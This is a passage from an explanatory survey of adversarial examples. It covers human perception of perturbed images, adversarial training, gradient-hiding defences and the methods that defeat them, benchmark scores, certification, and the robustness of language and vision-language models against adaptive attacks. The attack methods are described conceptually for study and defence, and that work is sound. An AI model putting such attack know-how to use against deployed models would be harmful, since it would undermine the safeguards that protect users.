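People often miss perturbations even when they are looking for them. Zhao and colleagues showed viewers 50 images, half of them altered by their improved version of M-Attack. Viewers flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also wrongly flagged more of the unaltered images at 8/255 than at 16/255, so some of their correct flags at the smaller budget were probably guesses.

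In a second test, ten people picked the 20 images out of 40 that looked most perturbed to them. They picked 84% of the images made by AnyAttack, 54% of those made by SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those made by each of two versions of M-Attack. All four attacks used the same ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, so this is another case where changes with equal norms were not equally visible. The percentages only rank the attacks, because all 40 images were perturbed and people had to pick half of them. The average would have been 50% however visible the changes were.

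### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations influence people when the task is hard. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers perturbed the pictures towards the wrong answer using ten networks, with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the eye. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

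People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation hardly affects networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analysed what appear to be the same data and put the increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points.

A perturbation could cause mistakes just by hiding important details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than hide details.

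People generally still named the original object when they had unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat-and-dog task, people made mistakes on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers acknowledge that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

The brief display was also meant to limit feedback between visual areas, which should make the brain work more like a network that processes an image in a single pass. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, compared which images people and networks get wrong and concluded that the differences are already present at an early stage. This casts doubt on how much limiting feedback helps.

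### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a network had labeled an image. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people. Many of the images were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. A network had confidently labeled each pattern as an object; AlexNet, for example, labeled a golden blob as a bagel. In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74% of the time.

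For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who did better than chance, usually more than 80%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated the average agreement instead.

| Images and choices | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
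| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a person counted as better than chance if they matched the network on at least two of the 48 images. By this count, 88% of people agreed with the network, but 45% would have done so without seeing the images. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images.

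Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from colour and shape. For ten of the patterns, they offered three wrong labels that also suited the picture. An orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, was shown with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. The network had chosen its label from 1,000 possibilities with more than 99% confidence.

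The critique is convincing about the size of the effect. People can often see what a pattern has in common with the network's label, but they can't usually pick that label over others that share the same colours and shapes. Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish between looking like a bagel and looking to be one. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, though they say this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than how people recognise objects.

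### Choosing between two versions of one picture

Veerabadran and colleagues found that smaller perturbations also influenced people's choices, even with no time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, with 389 people, the researchers perturbed one version towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". The original photograph showed neither, so it gave people no reason to prefer either version, and even a weak influence could show up in their choices.

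In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, choices leaned towards the perturbation's target by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The effect grew as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255, but was statistically reliable even at 2/255. People chose differently from the same pair when the question changed from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like", so they weren't simply picking the more distorted version.

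When people had to name altered pictures shown one at a time, they made few mistakes, even with perturbations of 16/255. So a perturbation can influence people while leaving their answers almost unchanged. Similarly, readers in the text experiments usually gave a reworded review the right sentiment, although the wording seemed odd to them.

The perturbations influence people much less than they influence networks. At 2/255, people chose the perturbation's target 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. That is 2 points above chance for people and 35 for the network. Inattention probably explains a little of this gap. The effects on people and networks also correlated only weakly across individual images (0.13 to 0.29), so the two share some sensitivity but often respond to different images.

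### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The effect on people is much larger when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, untargeted perturbations made about 90% of answers differ from the original class. With targeted perturbations, people chose the intended wrong animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

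These perturbations are large. A norm of 30 spread over 150,528 numbers is a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps out of 255, whereas Sen and colleagues' viewers typically noticed an adversarial perturbation of the macaw at about 2 steps. But size alone doesn't explain the result, since ordinary networks' perturbations had the same norm. Adversarially trained networks seem to ignore many patterns that people also ignore, so an attack on them has to change something that people use. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found a similar difference using another method. People recognised images generated from a robust network more easily than those from an ordinary one.

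A perturbation this large can change the right answer, as with the handwritten 3 that came to look like a 7, and this may sometimes happen even at standard budgets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some perturbations of 8/255 that fooled its classifier on small photographs also seemed to change what people saw. This was an informal observation rather than an experiment, but if it is right, tests of robust accuracy count some reasonable answers as errors.

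Gaziv and colleagues found that it took about twice as large a perturbation to disrupt people as to disrupt a similar robust network by the same amount. This gap is much smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks, but people and robust networks may still draw different boundaries between classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers without a time limit.

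The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other viewers matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' result is less poor than it sounds, because the two being compared always gave opposite answers. Whenever one matched a person's choice, the other didn't, so their average had to be 50%. The more informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the rest, although their robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%.

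A fairer test involved 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while people's answers matched each other's 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues argue that perturbations could transfer from robust networks to people even if the two share only some of their boundaries, which would reconcile their results with those of Gaziv and colleagues.

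Comparisons with brain activity are also mixed. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans of people viewing photographs and found that models built on robust networks had more brain-like sensitivities than models built on ordinary ones. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another but not recordings from macaque visual cortex.

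## How far training and certification make models resistant

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each input instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the result were close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget.

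For CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a small batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
3. Run seven steps of projected gradient descent against the current weights, each changing pixel values by 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.
5. Hold the perturbations fixed and change the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.

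The next time an image comes up, the weights have changed, so the network needs a new perturbation for it.

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but the last step can ignore this because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

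Small networks failed at adversarial training. Some gave every image the same answer, although ordinary training could teach them to classify well. Mądry and colleagues explain that the decision boundary has to go around a whole box of perturbed versions of each image instead of a single point, so it must be more complicated, which requires a larger network.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training is slow because each training step includes an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

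Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation but can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 12/255 had 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A variant that first adds random noise to the image had 62.56% clean accuracy and 30.17% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this variant nearly matched the robust accuracy of ten-step training at the smallest of four perturbation budgets (22.7% against 23.8%), but fell to zero at the largest, where ten-step training kept 4.1%.

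Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. If faint patterns help identify ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, a network that must ignore them loses useful information.

Resistance is mostly limited to the kind of change used in training. *SparsePGD Poster* reports results for attacks that can change any 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels by any amount. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 87.4%, but only 5.3% under these attacks, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0%.

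### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can stop gradient attacks without moving the decision boundary. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change which logit is highest for any image, so every adversarial example still works. But a margin of 8 for "bus" over "ostrich" becomes 800, and the softmax probability of "ostrich" becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the usual loss also rounds to zero, so projected gradient descent can't use it to choose how to change the image.

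*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which published defences hid the gradient, and a way to get around each.

| What hides the gradient | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|
| A step with no useful gradient, such as a filter that rounds pixel values | Run the filter as usual, but compute the gradient as if it did nothing |
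| Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes | Search only among images that the chain leaves unchanged |

The first method works because a filter has to leave ordinary images almost unchanged, so the attacker can get a roughly correct gradient by treating the filter as if it did nothing. The errors tend to average out, though the attack may take more steps.

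Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, measured without the adversarial training that some of them also used, and the seventh to 55% on handwritten digits. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% against changes limited to half the size.

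Five signs suggest that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

None of these signs could appear if the gradient attack were working properly. For instance, an attacker who can change images without limit can turn every one into the same grey square. But a defence can show none of the signs and still hide its gradient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the list as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

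### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers needed a test that didn't depend on how hard each defence's inventors had tried to break it. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

1. Projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, using the ordinary loss.
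2. A targeted version that uses a ratio of logits as its loss.
3. FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

The second attack uses a ratio of two differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the ratio. Square Attack gives some protection against other ways of hiding the gradient, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

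Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all ordinary networks to below 10%. The paper also cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Ease of detection matters little for measuring robust accuracy, but it affects how dangerous an attack would be in practice.

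In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They excluded networks with zero gradients, random outputs or an internal search procedure. These three features closely match the three kinds of hidden gradient. They also accepted results from attacks designed for a particular defence. A late-2020 version of RobustBench includes four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 2%.

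### The highest scores in 2026

The table shows the highest scores on RobustBench for three image collections, beside the best clean accuracy of any ordinary network. The figures for ImageNet and the ordinary networks come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the rest come from RobustBench.

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
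| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet budget is half that of the other two, so ImageNet isn't necessarily easier to defend than CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet score may also be too high. It belongs to MeanSparse, a defence that removes small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it, using Athalye and colleagues' method for steps without a useful gradient, lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack. AutoAttack, the standard test, can therefore overestimate robustness when a defence hides the gradient.

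Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary ones is also unfair in one respect, because the ordinary ones often have different designs and more training data. When Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for an ordinary network of the same design.

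Progress was fast for several years. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' approach reaches 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network in late 2020 reached 65.87%, and the record rose to 73.71% in 2024. On ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61%. But in July 2026, Bunzel found no entry on RobustBench newer than 2024.

### Larger networks and human limits

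Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the CIFAR-10 record, wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss on perturbed images with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and it depends on how realistic the artificial images are.

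According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, then beat it by about one percentage point.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. That is roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The prediction goes far beyond the measured range, so I trust the conclusion that scaling alone is impractical more than the 90% figure.

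Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better than their network. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that the network had misclassified. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The study suggests that faulty test images help explain why neither the network nor people reach 100% accuracy. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most viewers gave the same wrong answer. A horse might now look like a deer, for example. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%. Faulty images therefore explain part of the gap between the network and people, but about 17 percentage points remain.

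Three viewers from the research team are too few to establish a human limit, and the close match with the predicted 90% could be a coincidence. The viewers also misread some of the images when they were unperturbed. On the other hand, AutoAttack had aimed these perturbations at the network, and an attack aimed at the viewers might have fooled them more often.

Work since then has brought small gains rather than a new approach. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), adding a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its accuracy under several attacks by 4.99 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but modestly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks are also improving. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows six ImageNet photographs that a network still classified correctly after two older attacks changed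 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each. A new attack succeeded on all six, so the older attacks had made the network look more robust than it was.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's answer, so it holds against any attack that stays within that limit, including ones not yet invented. Certifying a linear classifier's answer takes one calculation of the distance from the input to the decision boundary, but for a deep network that distance is usually far too hard to compute exactly.

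Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, A, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the majority answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

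r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the point on a standard bell curve with a share p below it.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities:

1. A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r.
2. The cloud loses the most votes for A if a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement, separates the copies labelled A from the rest. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
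3. By the same reasoning, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
4. A stays ahead as long as the first value is greater than the second, and solving for r gives the formula.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326, so

r = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

At that distance, the worst possible classifier would split the votes evenly between A and B. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about 5 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 numbers, it changes each by less than one step.

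Nobody can measure p_A exactly, so the method uses the votes to estimate a lower bound. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is about 1.9. A hundred times as much computation therefore increases the radius by only about half.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes, but it also obscures fine details in the images the network must learn to classify. With σ = 0.5, a typical change to a pixel value is half the range from black to full brightness. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, which is about a third of a brightness step per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.

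### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the majority vote, so it doesn't apply to the same network answering once without noise. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier that mistakes a bus for an ostrich can still be certified. Because p_A is estimated from random samples, there is also a small chance, such as one in 1,000, that a certificate is wrong.

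The guarantee covers only perturbations within the stated radius, measured in the stated norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 doesn't cover all such perturbations. On an ImageNet photograph, even the smaller ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of about 6, and shifting the picture by one pixel can produce an even larger one. An input that fails to get a certificate may still be robust, since the true decision boundary may be much farther away than the worst case assumed in the proof.

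### Certificates for a list of synonyms

Text can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts the way pixel values can, but the number of possible word replacements is finite. A certificate for text usually starts with a fixed list of allowed synonyms for each word, then proves that no combination of them changes the model's answer.

This is easy if the classifier adds up a score for each word. Suppose "plot" adds 0.2 to the margin of "negative" and "thin" adds 1.5, for a total of 1.7. The lowest-scoring synonym for "plot" adds 0.1, and the lowest-scoring one for "thin" adds 0.4. The worst combination still has a margin of 0.5, so the answer is certified. Even for a 20-word sentence with 50 synonyms per word, finding the worst version requires computing only 20 × 51 = 1,020 scores.

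In a deep network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so this shortcut fails. In 2019, Jia and colleagues used interval bounds instead. The method finds the lowest and highest values that each number in a word's embedding can take, then computes the range of every activation, layer by layer. If the lowest possible final margin is above zero, no combination of synonyms can change the answer.

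The ranges are often much too wide. The made-up embeddings in the HotFlip example were (1, 1) for "thin", (1.4, 0.8) for "slight" and (2.5, 1.5) for "sparse". A unit that subtracts the second number from the first gives 0, 0.6 and 1.0. But the method uses only the range of each number, 1 to 2.5 for the first and 0.8 to 1.5 for the second, so it calculates a range from −0.5 to 1.7. Such errors accumulate over the layers, which makes the method hard to use on large transformers. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts what it can learn.

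Randomised smoothing can also be applied to text by replacing words with random synonyms in each copy of the text. It uses only the model's answers, so it works for larger models, but it requires running the model many times per text.

Such a certificate covers only the word substitutions on its list, so an unlisted word, a typing error or a rewritten sentence falls outside the guarantee. If the list is too broad, the certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer to sentences with different meanings, which is undesirable. Mapping every group of synonyms to one word before classification would make the proof trivial, much as Unicode normalisation does for different encodings of "é", but it would erase the differences between the words.

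### Training language models and image encoders

Developers can apply the min-max idea to language models, but finding the worst token replacements during training takes far too many model runs. A faster method perturbs the embeddings instead, using a few gradient steps as for images, and trains the model to behave correctly anyway. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained this way also became more resistant to attacks made of real tokens.

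That result is encouraging because training covers only a small region around each embedding, and a replacement token can lie well outside it. The region also contains many points that match no token, so some of the training may go towards resisting changes that nobody could type. As with image defences, these defences have to be tested against later attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks adapted to each defence had broken most of the published language-model defences they examined.

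For vision-language models, the obvious place to start is the image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of CLIP's encoder to minimise

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖E_new(x + δ) − E_old(x)‖²,

so that the new encoder's vector for a perturbed image stays close to the original encoder's vector for the clean one. This needs no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. They trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, whereas the most successful attacks on commercial models used 16/255. Outsiders can't check whether those models have robust encoders.

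### Does size or longer reasoning help?

Larger models are somewhat more resistant to some changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each doubling of model size reduced the success rate of attacks on image models by the same small amount. For two CLIP encoders trained on the same two billion images, the average success rate was 9.4% against the smaller and 6.5% against the larger. These attacks didn't use gradients, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models resist the worst perturbation within a given size limit.

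Howe and colleagues found that size alone didn't reliably make language models more robust, though larger models learned more from adversarial training. Size probably helps most when a change makes the input harder to read, since a more capable model can often recover the meaning. Size gives no particular protection against someone who searches for weak points in that specific model.

Longer reasoning makes models more resistant in some cases. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that many attacks on its o1 models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with some exceptions. Reasoning also helped Qwen3-30B with maths problems that had an invisible character after every letter. The original letters were still among the tokens, so the model could work out what the problem said.

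Extended thinking hardly protected Claude Sonnet 4.6 from altered images, possibly because the language model receives only the encoder's vectors. When a photograph has been perturbed, those vectors may hold too little information about the original object for the model to recover it by reasoning.
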